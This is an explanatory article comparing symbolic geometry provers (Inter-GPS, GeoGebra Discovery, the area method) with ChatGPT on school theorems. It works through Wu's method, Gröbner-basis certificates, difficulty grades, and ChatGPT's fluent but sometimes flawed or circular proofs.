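# Correct answers and readable reasoning in geometry: symbolic solvers and language models

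## What a solver returns and what a reader needs

Automated geometry problem solving is the study of computer programs that prove theorems about figures or calculate their lengths, angles and areas. *FormalGeo* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) traces the subject back to Herbert Gelernter's 1959 theorem-proving machine, which searched backwards from the statement it had to prove. In the 1970s the mathematician Wu Wen-tsun found a way to turn geometry problems into polynomial equations that a computer could process mechanically. The problems are either proof problems, which require an argument, or calculation problems, which require a number. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Geometry Problem Solving* (Ma, Wang and Jin, 2025) notes that the expected output for a calculation problem is a short answer, and the full reasoning is optional.

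Two kinds of program now solve geometry problems. A symbolic solver takes the problem in a formal language and derives the result by fixed rules or by algebra. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes the problem in ordinary words, often with the picture, and writes a solution in ordinary words.

A small problem shows the difference. In triangle ABC, AB = AC and the angle at A is 40°, and the task is to find the angle at B. The bare answer is 70°.

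### What goes into a symbolic solver and what comes out

A symbolic solver cannot use the problem as it stands. A person or another program first has to translate the text and the diagram into the solver's language, a step known as formalisation. In FormalGeo, the formal system that Zhang and colleagues built for plane geometry, the triangle comes out roughly like this:

```
Shape(AB,BC,CA)
Equal(LengthOfLine(AB),LengthOfLine(AC))
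Equal(MeasureOfAngle(CAB),40)
Value(MeasureOfAngle(ABC))
```

The first line describes the figure, the next two state what the problem gives, and the last sets the goal.

From there the solver keeps a growing set of known facts. Its theorems are if-then rules: when the "if" part matches facts already in the set, the solver adds the "then" part. Inter-GPS, a solver for textbook problems that Lu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-GPS*, describe, works this way with a library of only 17 theorems. It applies rules, tries to solve the equations it has collected for the unknown, and on success returns the number together with the list of theorems it applied. A solver's own record of its rules, in order and with the facts each one used, is its trace. For the 40° triangle a trace might read:

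| Step | Fact | Reason | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB = AC | given | |
| 2 | angle A = 40° | given | |
| 3 | ABC is isosceles | definition of isosceles | 1 |
| 4 | angle B = angle C | base angles of an isosceles triangle | 3 |
| 5 | A + B + C = 180° | angle sum of a triangle | |
| 6 | angle B = 70° | solving the equations | 2, 4, 5 |

An algebraic prover is a symbolic solver that goes by way of coordinates. Put B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y) with y above zero, and write t for tan 40°, about 0.839. The problem becomes:

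- AB = AC gives 2x − 1 = 0.
- Angle A = 40° gives y = t(x² − x + y²).
- Substituting x = ½ gives 4ty² − 4y − t = 0, so y ≈ 1.374.
- Then tan B = y/x ≈ 2.747, and B = 70°.

For a proof, the program has to show that the equation for the conclusion follows from the equations for the hypotheses. If the hypotheses are p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0 and the conclusion is q = 0, one way is to find polynomials c₁, …, cₙ with q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ, because the right-hand side is zero whenever the hypotheses hold. For example, suppose AB = AC and we want to prove that angles B and C are equal. In these coordinates, the hypothesis is p = 2x − 1 = 0 and the conclusion is q = y(1 − 2x) = 0, so q = −y·p. This equation proves the base-angle theorem but is a poor way to learn it, and for a harder problem the equation can be pages long.

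Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off across the whole field between how readable a method's proofs are and how many problems it can solve. Programs that search for a traditional proof produce something a person can read but manage only a small set of theorems. Algebraic methods cover far more problems, but their expressions are hard to check by hand. Methods that calculate with geometric quantities such as areas fall in between, giving readable proofs only for problems that the chosen quantities can express.

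### The guarantee covers only the formal statement

If the rules are sound and the program has no bugs, a solver's conclusion follows from the formal statement, but the formal statement may not match the problem somebody asked. Suppose the program reading the diagram misplaces a tick mark and writes AB = BC instead of AB = AC. The equal angles are then A and C, both 40°, and the solver returns 100° for B with no errors in its trace.

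Solvers often fail because they work from an incorrect formal description of the problem. Inter-GPS answered 57.5% of its test questions correctly when it translated the text and diagram itself, and 78.3% when Lu and colleagues gave it the correct formal description.

Other slips are harder to see. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) translated geometry problems into Lean, a formal language whose small core program checks every step of a proof. They point out that "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on the whole line, on the segment including its ends, or strictly between B and C, and that Lean accepts all three. Three experts voted on 200 machine-made translations and judged 157 faithful to the original problem. The team's prover then found counterexamples to 22 of those 157, so the experts had approved statements that were false as written.

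When a translated problem is false, it is usually missing a condition on the order of points or a non-degeneracy condition, an assumption such as "these three points do not lie on one line". One translated problem from the 2007 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began with a parallelogram ABCD, but the Lean version allowed all four points to lie on one line, with B and C at the same point. The theorem is false in that case. Of 43 past IMO problems, the prover solved 29 as translated and refuted 14, then proved all 14 after experts corrected the statements.

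A counterexample can reveal a mistranslation only if the mistranslation makes the theorem false. Shen and colleagues' prover also proved 17 statements that the experts had rejected as unfaithful. These proofs are valid, but they prove something other than the original problem. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a widely used benchmark of formalised competition problems, a model that proves an oversimplified version of a problem still gets full credit.

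*CriticLean* (2025) lists leaving out the condition that A, B and C form a triangle as a typical translation error. In the running example this omission would not matter, since three points on a line cannot make an angle of 40°. But the coordinate version needs the condition that y is positive. Without it, the quadratic has a second root, y ≈ −0.18, which belongs to a triangle with 140° at A and 20° at B.

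### How a language model writes a solution

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a solution, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training on a lot of mathematics makes true and relevant sentences likely. But no part of this process checks a new sentence against established facts, as a symbolic solver does before it adds a statement. *Towards Geometry Problem Solving in the Large Model Era* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly separates solvers that keep to formal deduction from neural networks that approximate the whole reasoning process as a black box.

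Inter-GPS uses a small model of the same general type as a language model to guess, token by token, which theorems to try. A bad guess does little harm, because the solver applies a theorem only if its conditions hold. When a language model writes the solution itself, a bad guess becomes part of the proof. Many current models draft at length and review their work before answering, which catches some errors. Some can also call a calculator or a prover, but without such a call, the model generates its review by the same process as its draft.

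A correct solution in prose might run:

> Since AB = AC, the angles opposite these sides are equal, so angle B = angle C. The three angles of a triangle add up to 180°, which leaves 140° for B and C together. Each is therefore 70°.

And here is an equally fluent one:

> Extend BA beyond A. The exterior angle at A is 180° − 40° = 140°. An exterior angle of a triangle is always twice each of the opposite interior angles, so angle B is 140° ÷ 2 = 70°.

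The last sentence of the second solution relies on a false rule, that an exterior angle is twice each of the two opposite interior angles. An exterior angle equals their sum, so it is twice each of them only when they are equal. The solution never states that AB = AC, the one fact that would have justified this step. In a triangle with angles of 40°, 60° and 80°, the same reasoning gives 70° for both of the larger angles.

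Translating the prose into a formal language makes it possible to check it there, but the translation can misrepresent what the prose says. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates and checks proofs written by students. Experts found that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, the ones that most need checking, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In some of these cases, the student's version would not compile in Lean, and the system corrected it without being asked.

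### Four properties of a solution

Answer correctness means that the final answer matches the reference, whatever the steps. Every version of the solution above has it, because each ends in 70°. Process correctness is stricter and requires each step to be true and follow from earlier ones. The exterior-angle passage fails this test, so it is a false positive, which is a solution with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step. A bare "70°" has no steps, so its process correctness can't be judged.

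*Measuring the Readability of Geometric Proofs* (Quaresma and Graziani, 2023) defines readability as the ease with which a reader can understand a written text. It depends on the reader. Someone comfortable with polynomials can check q = −y·p in a few seconds, while a twelve-year-old can't use it at all. Readability is also independent of truth, since the false passage is about as easy to read as the correct one.

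Faithfulness is harder to judge. A faithful explanation shows what actually produced the answer, and a reader can't check that from the text alone. A program could find 70° by solving the quadratic and then print the paragraph about base angles. The answer would be right, and every step would be true and simple enough for a child to follow, but the program would never have used the base-angle theorem. A solver that prints the rules it applied avoids this problem, provided nobody rewrites the printout. A language model has no such record to print, so it is an open question each time whether its written steps match the computation that led to the answer.

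This literature also uses "faithful" to describe translations. Shen and colleagues call a formal statement faithful when it captures the original problem, and *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) extends the term to formal proofs that reach their conclusion in the same way as a written argument. Both uses concern whether one text matches another, whereas a faithful explanation matches the process behind the answer.

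### Five levels of output

Quaresma and Graziani sort the output of geometry provers into five levels, which give a rough scale for comparing systems. They call a proof synthetic if it is derived from geometric theorems, and semi-synthetic if it combines such theorems with algebra on geometric quantities.

| Level | What the prover returns | The 40° triangle at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only "proved" or "not proved" | "70°", with nothing else |
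| 2 | A proof whose steps have no geometric description, as in algebraic methods | The equations in x, y and t |
| 3 | A semi-synthetic proof in the prover's own language | The six-step trace, in the solver's notation |
| 4 | A synthetic or semi-synthetic proof in natural language | The paragraph about base angles |
| 5 | The same, with a matching figure | That paragraph beside a drawing with the equal sides and angles marked |

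The fit is loose in places. For instance, the trace of the 40° problem is fully synthetic but sits at level 3 because of its language. *Taxonomies of Geometric Problems*, an earlier paper by Quaresma, Santos and colleagues that uses the same scale, explains that the upper levels matter because the existing numerical measures of readability assume a reader who is expert in the prover's language, and everyone else needs synthetic proofs in natural language. Quaresma and Graziani admit that nobody had tested those measures, or their own new one, on readers.

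The scale has a bigger limitation when it is applied to language models. Its designers had provers in mind, and a prover's steps are valid if the program works, so the levels describe only the form of the output. The exterior-angle passage would get level 4, the same as the correct paragraph. A language model's level therefore means little until somebody has checked the steps.

### Who needs which property

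A pupil needs true steps in a form they can follow. The US Common Core school standards, which Quaresma and colleagues quote, list both theorems from the trace, base angles and angle sum, among those that pupils should learn to prove. Neither the bare answer nor the quadratic helps pupils learn to prove them. A teacher needs the same things, but a false positive does more harm in teaching because a whole class will copy a wrong rule that gives the right answer on the board. An examiner marking multiple choice only needs to check the answers, while one who gives credit for working has to judge each step.

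Somebody auditing an AI system instead wants to know how it will behave on problems that nobody has tried yet, so faithfulness matters most. If the exterior-angle rule produced the 70°, the auditor can predict a wrong answer whenever the two base angles differ. But if something else produced the number and the text came afterwards, the auditor can learn little about the next answer from checking the text, however carefully.

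Most published scores measure only whether the answer is correct. Ma and colleagues find that existing benchmarks mainly use multiple-choice questions, which allow guessing, that most datasets don't annotate intermediate steps, and that the field has no standard method for grading reasoning. Even a symbolic solver's score can include luck. In the Inter-GPS tests, a question counted as correct if the right option was nearest to the computed value, and when the solver found no value within its step limit, it picked one of the four options at random. On such a test, both prose solutions to the 40° triangle and a lucky guess get the same mark.

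## GeoGebra Discovery and ChatGPT on the same school theorems

GeoGebra is free mathematics software in which pupils draw a figure, drag its points and watch what changes. Botana, Recio and Vélez report in *On Using GeoGebra and ChatGPT for Geometric Discovery* (2024) that it has more than 100 million users. A small group of mathematicians in Linz and Madrid maintains GeoGebra Discovery, an experimental version with a stronger algebraic prover. Since 2024, members of this group have given the same theorems to their prover and to ChatGPT, so the outputs can be compared directly. They built one of the two systems, but if anything they marked ChatGPT too generously.

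### From a figure to equations

Proving the base-angle theorem took only one multiplication because its conclusion was a multiple of its single hypothesis. Most theorems have several hypotheses and points that depend on one another, so a prover needs a mechanical method for getting from the hypotheses to the conclusion (called the "thesis" in this literature).

Take the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram ABCD bisect each other. Put A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and D at (u, v), which forces C to be (1 + u, v). The coordinates u and v are free and can take any value. The diagonals cross at E = (x, y), and x and y depend on u and v. In polynomials:

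- E lies on AC: h₁ = vx − (1 + u)y = 0.
- E lies on BD: h₂ = v(x − 1) − (u − 1)y = 0.
- Thesis, that E is halfway between A and C: g = 2x − (1 + u) = 0. (This is the horizontal half of the thesis. The vertical half, 2y = v, works the same way.)

Wu's method begins by putting the hypotheses into triangular form, where each equation adds only one new dependent coordinate. Subtracting h₁ from h₂ removes x and leaves f₁ = 2y − v, whose only dependent coordinate is y. The other equation, f₂ = h₁, then adds x.

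The method next divides the thesis by these equations, starting with the one that contains x. Dividing 2x by vx would produce the fraction 2/v, so the program first multiplies the thesis by v. This is pseudo-division, and whatever is left over is the pseudo-remainder:

- v·g = 2·f₂ + (1 + u)(2y − v).

The leftover part no longer contains x and is a multiple of f₁, so dividing it by f₁ leaves no remainder. Altogether, v·g = 2f₂ + (1 + u)f₁.

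If the hypotheses hold, the right-hand side is zero, so either g = 0 or v = 0. When v = 0, the parallelogram collapses onto a line, its diagonals overlap, and E can be anywhere on that line. So the theorem needs the non-degeneracy condition v ≠ 0. Wu's method finds this condition as a by-product, because the division has to multiply by v. The Lean version of the 2007 olympiad problem about a parallelogram was missing a condition of this kind.

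The procedure is the same for olympiad problems, but the polynomials are much longer. A prover can also eliminate points using areas instead of coordinates, which keeps the steps closer to geometry.

### Deriving 1 = 0

GeoGebra Discovery proves theorems by contradiction. If the thesis g = 0 is false, then g has a reciprocal z, and zg − 1 = 0. This step, called the Rabinowitsch trick, expresses "the thesis is false" as a polynomial equation and adds one unknown. The program combines this equation with the hypotheses and looks for a multiplier for each polynomial so that the products sum to 1. If it finds them, the equations can't all hold, because the sum would have to be both 0 and 1.

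The program looks for the multipliers by computing a Gröbner basis, a set of polynomials with the same common solutions as the original ones. Dividing a polynomial by this set shows whether it is a combination of the originals. If the original equations contradict each other, the basis is just the number 1.

In the parallelogram example the contradiction does not appear at once, because a collapsed parallelogram satisfies the hypotheses and still breaks the thesis. So the program first eliminates x, y and z and asks what follows about the free coordinates alone. Since zg = 1 and vg = 0, it gets v = v·zg = z·vg = 0. In other words, the theorem can fail only when v = 0. The program rules that case out with the same trick, adding wv − 1 = 0 with another new unknown w, and now the sum works:

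- 1 = wz·(2f₂ + (1 + u)f₁) − zg·(wv − 1) − (zg − 1).

Each term on the right contains a bracket that the assumptions make zero.

For years GeoGebra Discovery showed users none of this. Kovács, Recio and Vélez (2024), in *Showing Proofs, Assessing Difficulty with GeoGebra Discovery*, explain that the program can decide whether a statement is generally true without writing out the final sum. It only has to check that the elimination leaves some non-zero condition on the free coordinates, such as v here. The computer algebra system Giac does this in the background, and the user gets "a kind of yes/no answer".

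Tolmos, Recio and Vélez, in *Evaluation of the difficulty of a geometric statement*, describe two GeoGebra Discovery commands. Prove confirms or denies a statement, and ProveDetails also lists the degenerate cases to avoid. Both are at level 1, or slightly above it, on Quaresma and Graziani's five-level scale.

The newer ShowProof command raises the program to level 2. It prints the coordinates, the equation for each step of the construction, any non-degeneracy conditions and the final sum. Kovács, Recio and Vélez (2024), in *Describing, through Maple, GeoGebra Discovery's new features*, add that users can get the output in nine languages and export it to Mathematica, Maple or Giac. The multipliers are hard to find but can be checked just by expanding brackets, so a user who distrusts GeoGebra can verify them in another program. Few outputs in this field are so easy to check, although the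 printout omits the search that found the multipliers.

Boutry, Braun and Narboux showed in a formalisation that the translation into coordinates can be proved from the axioms of Euclidean geometry. A theorem proved by algebra is therefore also a theorem of geometry, provided that the equations describe the right figure. Botana and colleagues cite this result to answer an older worry that such proofs are only about polynomials.

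### One theorem, three grades

ShowProof also prints a difficulty grade, which is the highest degree among the polynomials that multiply the hypotheses (and the negated thesis, in a proof by contradiction). The developers wanted a way to filter out trivial results, because GeoGebra Discovery can list every property it finds in a figure, and many are trivial, such as that the midpoint of AB is equally far from A and B. A theorem whose multipliers are plain numbers gets grade 0. Most classical school theorems get 1 or 2, according to Botana and colleagues, and a recent Austrian olympiad problem got 10.

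The theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point is a good test of what the grade measures. Write A = (a₁, a₂), B = (b₁, b₂) and C = (c₁, c₂), and let P = (x, y) be a point on the altitudes from A and from B. Two lines are perpendicular when the products of their horizontal and vertical differences add up to zero, so:

- P is on the altitude from A: H_A = (x − a₁)(c₁ − b₁) + (y − a₂)(c₂ − b₂) = 0.
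- P is on the altitude from B: H_B = (x − b₁)(c₁ − a₁) + (y − b₂)(c₂ − a₂) = 0.
- Thesis, that P is on the altitude from C: T = (x − c₁)(b₁ − a₁) + (y − c₂)(b₂ − a₂) = 0.

Expanding the brackets shows that T = H_B − H_A. That is the whole proof, and since the multipliers are 1 and −1, the grade is 0. (The identity shows that a point on two altitudes lies on the third. For the two altitudes to meet at all, A, B and C must not lie on one line.)

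ShowProof sets the theorem up differently, adding a helper point for each altitude. To draw the altitude from A, GeoGebra rotates side BC by 90°, moves it so that it starts at A, and labels the other end X, with coordinates (a₁ + b₂ − c₂, a₂ + c₁ − b₁). The altitude is then the line AX. The helper points increase the number of hypotheses from two to eight. To get back to the simple subtraction, the proof has to replace the helper coordinates, and each replacement multiplies a helper equation by a factor such as x − a₁. These factors have degree 1, so the grade is 1.

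GeoGebra Discovery also fixes A at (0, 0) and B at (0, 1) to save computing time, and with that change Kovács and colleagues report grade 2. The same theorem has therefore received three grades without getting any harder. Replacing a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ with numbers in the degree-1 identity gives another valid identity whose multipliers have degree at most 1, so the extra degree must come from how the program searches for its proof or writes it down.

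The form of a proof can raise its grade. In Pythagoras' theorem, the thesis T is exactly twice the hypothesis h that the angle is right, which gives grade 0. Written as a contradiction, the same proof is 1 = 2z·h − (zT − 1), and the unknown z raises the grade to 1. In their Maple slides, Kovács and colleagues list as an open question whether any algorithm guarantees the lowest possible degree. Without that guarantee, a grade is only an upper limit for one way of writing the theorem.

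Readability depends on the encoding too. Anyone who learned coordinates at school can check T = H_B − H_A in a few minutes. The usual geometric proof uses a larger triangle drawn through A, B and C, and takes some thought to find. The printout with eight hypotheses and helper points proves the same fact but is tedious to read. Kovács and colleagues doubt that geometric proofs are always easier to understand than algebraic ones. They think it may depend on the level of the statement and on the reader's mind, and they leave the question to future research on teaching. The altitude theorem supports their doubt only in the short encoding, which their program doesn't use.

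### ChatGPT's turn in 2024

Botana and Recio (2024), in *Geometric Loci and ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the equations of loci, the curves that one point traces while another moves, and it failed in most cases. Later that year, Botana and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GeoGebra Discovery three statements to prove. Two came from Gelernter's work on his 1959 theorem-proving machine, and the third was an inequality from the problem section of the *American Mathematical Monthly*. GeoGebra Discovery confirmed all three, and by the researchers' count ChatGPT failed only on the inequality. Chatbots have improved much since then, so the score is out of date, but the individual answers are still worth reading closely.

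**Midpoints.** In a quadrilateral ABCD, let E, F, G and H be the midpoints of AB, AC, CD and BD. The task is to prove that EFGH is a parallelogram. Gelernter's machine took about a minute to do this. ChatGPT used the midpoint theorem: in any triangle, a line drawn from the midpoint of one side to the midpoint of another runs parallel to the remaining side and has half its length. Applied to triangles ABD and ACD, the theorem shows that EH and FG are both parallel to AD and half its length. The same argument in two more triangles covers the other pair of sides. The proof is correct and would suit a school textbook.

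GeoGebra's proof that EF is parallel to GH has eight equations for the midpoints, a ninth for the negated thesis, and a sum of nine products that comes to 1. One of the products is

```
s5 * (((1/4 * v17) * v6) - (1/4 * v17))
```

where s5 is a midpoint equation, v6 a coordinate of C and v17 the extra unknown from the Rabinowitsch trick. The other pair of sides needs a second run. Every line is checkable, yet nothing in the printout would tell a pupil that the theorem is really about triangles with a shared side.

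Botana and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the same theorem in words, without letters for the points. ChatGPT chose its own letters, making E and F the midpoints of the sides AB and CD, and G and H the midpoints of the diagonals AC and BD. It worked out the vector from E to F as (C + D − A − B)/2 and the vector from G to H as (B + D − A − C)/2, and then declared them equal. They are equal only if B and C are the same point. With these letters, EF and GH are the diagonals of the parallelogram, not a pair of opposite sides. The theorem is true but this proof is wrong, so the answer is a false positive, although Botana and colleagues describe ChatGPT's reasoning as correct.

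When given only a picture, ChatGPT took the points to be the midpoints of the four sides and proved a different theorem. This is the same kind of error as formalising a theorem incorrectly.

In trapezoid ABCD, BC is parallel to AD, E and F are the midpoints of the diagonals AC and BD, and the line EF meets AB at M. The task is to prove that M is the midpoint of AB. Gelernter's machine got stuck after eight minutes. After its developers added the point K where the line CF meets AD, it succeeded in about half an hour.

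This auxiliary construction works because triangles BFC and DFK are congruent, so F is the midpoint of CK. Since E is the midpoint of CA, EF is parallel to AD by the midpoint theorem in triangle CAK, and therefore parallel to BC. In triangle ABC, a line through the midpoint of AC parallel to BC bisects AB.

ChatGPT argued, without K or any substitute for it, that the line EF "behaves as a midsegment" of the trapezoid, and that a midsegment joins the midpoints of the two sloping sides. It therefore assumed what it had to prove, that EF passes through the midpoint of a sloping side. The rest of the answer, including a long discussion of symmetry, adds nothing to the argument. Botana and colleagues count the proof as correct, though they noticed the problem in the version with a picture, where ChatGPT assumed that M was the midpoint of AB and concluded that MA = MB.

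When the theorem was stated in words, ChatGPT produced a valid coordinate solution. It placed the parallel sides at heights 0 and d, so the midpoints of the diagonals and of the other two sides all lie at height d/2.

GeoGebra also had trouble here. ProveDetails returned "true", but ShowProof reported that it could neither prove nor disprove the statement. This happened because the program defines the length j of BM through j² and the length k of AM through k², then tries to prove j = k. The algebra also allows j = −k, which a person would rule out because lengths are positive.

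Botana and colleagues used Maple to split the solutions of the hypotheses into twelve families. Only two describe a normal trapezoid, and they differ in one equation, which is j = k in one and j = −k in the other. Changing the thesis to j² = k² solved the problem, and the program gave this school theorem a grade of 13, higher than the grade of the Austrian olympiad problem.

If a triangle has sides a, b and c and its inscribed circle has radius r, then a⁶ + b⁶ + c⁶ ≥ 5184r⁶. GeoGebra Discovery confirmed this inequality for all non-degenerate triangles, but ShowProof can't yet produce a certificate for an inequality, so the user learned only that it is true.

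ChatGPT wrote a long proof that relies on this identity:

- a⁶ + b⁶ + c⁶ = (a² + b² + c²)(a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ − a²b² − b²c² − c²a²).

The right-hand side actually equals a⁶ + b⁶ + c⁶ − 3a²b²c². An equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 shows the error, since the left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 0.

Only two of ChatGPT's seven answers to these three statements prove what the question asked: the midpoint proof with the original letters and the coordinate solution for the trapezoid. Three experts in automated proof did not notice that two of the other answers were faulty, probably because the theorems were true and the prose was fluent.

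### Could the prover check the chatbot?

Vélez, Botana and Recio (2024), in *Using GeoGebra Discovery and ChatGPT for dealing with geometric statements*, propose that the chatbot write a readable proof and GeoGebra Discovery check the steps. A sceptical user could then check the certificates with other software.

Part of this already worked in the inequality example. ChatGPT's proof uses Weitzenböck's inequality, which states that a² + b² + c² is at least 4√3 times the triangle's area. A reader who doesn't know it can type it into GeoGebra Discovery, which confirms it. The program also finds an equivalent inequality on its own when a user asks how the two quantities are related.

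The proposal would have caught the false claim about the vectors, because EF and GH are unequal in almost any quadrilateral. It would have missed the circular trapezoid proof, because the line EF does contain the trapezoid's midsegment, as the proof says, and GeoGebra would confirm that statement and probably every other clear one in the answer. A prover that tests every statement against the whole figure checks only whether each step is true, not whether it follows from earlier ones. To find a circular argument, a checker has to keep track of which facts the proof has already established and which theorems it may use.

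### Which theorems are hard, and for whom?

In July 2026 the group returned to the comparison, this time looking for a standard for ranking problems by difficulty in contests and exams (Kovács, Recio and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing human perception, computer-algebra, and generative AI approaches for ranking elementary geometry*). They acknowledge in their slides that AI has been able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2025. They still want a prover, because a chatbot is a black box to its users, gives a different answer each time and may change with the next version.

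They compared four measures of a theorem's difficulty:

- **Algebraic:** the ShowProof grade.
- **Geometric:** the size of the proof that Java Geometry Expert finds. This program derives facts from geometric rules, and the size comes from the graph that links them.
- **Human:** opinions from interviews.
- **AI:** the number of characters in ChatGPT's proof.

In Szeged, Hungary, eleven 18-year-olds who specialise in mathematics rated 16 theorems. Master's students in São Paulo and Madrid and working teachers in Cuenca, Spain, judged a separate list of ten problems, among them the altitude theorem and Pythagoras. Some of the Szeged results:

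| Theorem | ShowProof grade | Size of geometric proof | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales (the angle in a semicircle is a right angle) | 4 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Intercept theorem | 7 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Tangent–secant theorem | 6 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Wallace–Simson line | 16 | 53 | 4.8 |
| Nine-point circle | 18 | 94 | 5.0 |
| Euler's line | 7 | 120 | 5.4 |

The algebraic and geometric measures had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.84 between the geometric measure and the human ratings, and −0.07, or almost none, between the human ratings and the length of ChatGPT's answer.

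Euler's line accounts for much of the difference between 0.58 and 0.84. The theorem states that three points of a triangle (where its altitudes meet, where its medians meet, and where the perpendicular bisectors of its sides meet) lie on one line. The students found it the hardest theorem, and its geometric proof is the largest. ShowProof gives it a 7, the same score as the intercept theorem about parallel lines, whose geometric proof is the smallest in the table. Proving Euler's line with coordinates is a fairly routine calculation, but proving it from school theorems takes a long argument, and the geometric measure reflects that length.

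However, the slides give both an algebraic and a geometric value for only ten theorems. With ten pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 0.58 falls short. The 0.84 does pass, but it comes from fewer than ten theorems, two of which, Thales' theorem and its converse, have identical values.

The researchers were surprised by the correlation of −0.07. They had given ChatGPT the theorems in the file format of Java Geometry Expert, so they tried again with DescribeStatement, a GeoGebra Discovery command that writes out the construction and the thesis in ordinary language. The length of ChatGPT's answer now correlated at 0.41 with the algebraic measure, 0.37 with the geometric one and 0.50 with the human ratings. With fourteen theorems, the number in the Szeged table, none of these correlations would be significant at the 5% level. The change is still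 interesting because the theorems were the same and only the input differed. Kovács and colleagues also found the new proofs more reliable, but they don't report how many were correct.

Text length is a weak measure of difficulty. The slides suggest that ChatGPT tends to explain everything at a standard length and rarely says that it does not know. A circular proof can be as long as a sound one, and a padded proof of an easy theorem can be longer than a neat proof of a hard one. The researchers credit ChatGPT with correct calculations and suitable ideas, often the same as those in textbooks. But they also list incomplete or wrong overall arguments and "circular proofs and other 'surprises'", two years after the trapezoid example. They conclude that a person must check the answers, and that a chatbot's estimate of difficulty needs a second check by an algorithm whose workings are open.

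### In the classroom

None of these studies tested whether pupils learn from a ShowProof printout or a ChatGPT proof. The closest recent evidence comes from teachers. For *Teaching Geometric Proof with Tech*, Harriman, Ni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 tools and interviewed 18 geometry teachers in the United States between July and September 2024. The teachers' experience of chatbots is therefore from the same period as the comparison with the trapezoid.

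All 18 teachers used GeoGebra or similar software for exploring. Pupils drag a point, notice that two lines stay parallel and form a guess, then return to pen and paper for the proof. One teacher called the software "proof-adjacent", and ten used no software made for proofs. Harriman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Komatsu and Jones that observed pupils directly. Those pupils had both software and paper available, and they also discovered properties on the screen and worked out their proofs on paper.

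A big advantage of paper is that pupils can write on the diagram. Every teacher in the study taught pupils to mark equal sides and angles as they establish them, because the marks show which theorem might apply next. Pupils can't do this with a ShowProof printout, because its equations refer to v13 and v14 instead of sides and angles. ChatGPT's proof of the midpoint theorem would be far more useful, since a pupil could follow it triangle by triangle with a pencil.

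Harriman and colleagues describe the output of provers in geometry software as binary, either proved or "not provable". Their review covers GeoGebra's older prover but not ShowProof, though the difference is probably small for a pupil. Teachers want each step to have a reason that the class has learned, and "multiply equation 5 by this polynomial" doesn't give pupils such a reason.

The evidence is better for programs that follow the pupil's own proof. Harriman and colleagues cite the Geometry Tutor of the 1980s, which raised pupils' test scores by one standard deviation compared with those of other pupils of the same teacher. They also cite research, not specific to geometry, in which feedback from a language model produced the same learning gains as feedback from educators.

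Their proposal resembles the GeoGebra group's in that a language model writes the feedback and a prover catches its mistakes. The important difference is that their prover would accept only theorems from the school course and would locate the faulty step, which is what the trapezoid proof needed.

Valid steps can still be unsuitable for a class. DeltaMath, a practice website that some of the teachers used, has a proof in which two neighbouring angles are equal because the lines that form them are perpendicular. Pupils have to state separately that each angle is a right angle before stating that the two are equal. The teachers would write this as a single step, and they expected the extra lines to confuse their pupils.

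## The area method: a prover designed to print readable proofs

GeoGebra Discovery's certificates are easy to check, but a reader learns little about the figure from their equations. In the 1990s, Chou, Gao and Zhang tried to get the power of algebra without that drawback. They put the aim in the title of a 1996 paper, *Automated generation of readable proofs with geometric invariants*. Their prover also calculates, but with areas and lengths that a reader can find in the drawing.

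In *The Area Method*, Janičić, Narboux and Quaresma (2009) call the method probably the most successful one for producing readable geometry proofs by machine. All three had programmed versions of it, so their assessment isn't independent, but they describe the method in enough detail for others to judge it.

### Areas instead of coordinates

The method expresses every theorem in three quantities:

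- The signed area of a triangle, area(ABC). It is positive if the route from A to B to C runs anticlockwise and negative if it runs clockwise. So area(ABC) = area(BCA), but area(ACB) = −area(ABC).
- The ratio of two segments on the same line or on parallel lines, such as AF/FB. It is positive if both segments point the same way, as they do when F lies between A and B. Turning one segment round changes the sign, so AF/FB = −AF/BF.
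- The Pythagoras difference, pyth(ABC) = AB² + CB² − AC². By Pythagoras' theorem, it is zero when the angle at B is a right angle.

These are enough to express most of the relations in a school geometry course:

| Property | As an equation |
|---|---|
| A, B and C lie on one line | area(ABC) = 0 |
| AB is parallel to CD | area(ACD) = area(BCD) |
| AB is perpendicular to CD | pyth(ACD) = pyth(BCD) |
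| O is the midpoint of AB | AO/OB = 1 |
| Angle ABC equals angle DEF | area(ABC) · pyth(DEF) = area(DEF) · pyth(ABC) |

The second row works because triangles ACD and BCD share the side CD, so equal signed areas mean that A and B are equally far from CD and on the same side of it. The last row works because 4 · area(ABC)/pyth(ABC) is the tangent of the angle at B.

### Removing points in reverse order

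A theorem enters the program as a recipe for drawing the figure, followed by an equation to prove. The recipe can use five kinds of step:

1. Choose any point.
2. Take the point where two lines meet, each line running through two existing points.
3. Take the foot of the perpendicular from a point to a line.
4. Start at a point and move parallel to a segment, by a chosen multiple of its length.
5. Start at one end of a segment and move at right angles to it, by a chosen multiple of its length.

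Points from the first step are free, and all others are constructed. The program removes the constructed points from the equation one at a time, in reverse order of construction. To remove a point, it uses an elimination lemma, a theorem that expresses a quantity containing the point in terms of earlier points only. Thirteen lemmas cover every combination of construction step and quantity.

The lemma for midpoints is a simple example. If M is the midpoint of BC, then area(XYM) = ½ area(XYB) + ½ area(XYC) for any points X and Y. The right side doesn't contain M.

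When only free points remain, the program checks whether the two sides of the equation are equal. If they are, the theorem is true, apart from degenerate cases. If they still differ after the program has written everything in terms of independent quantities, some choice of values gives a counterexample.

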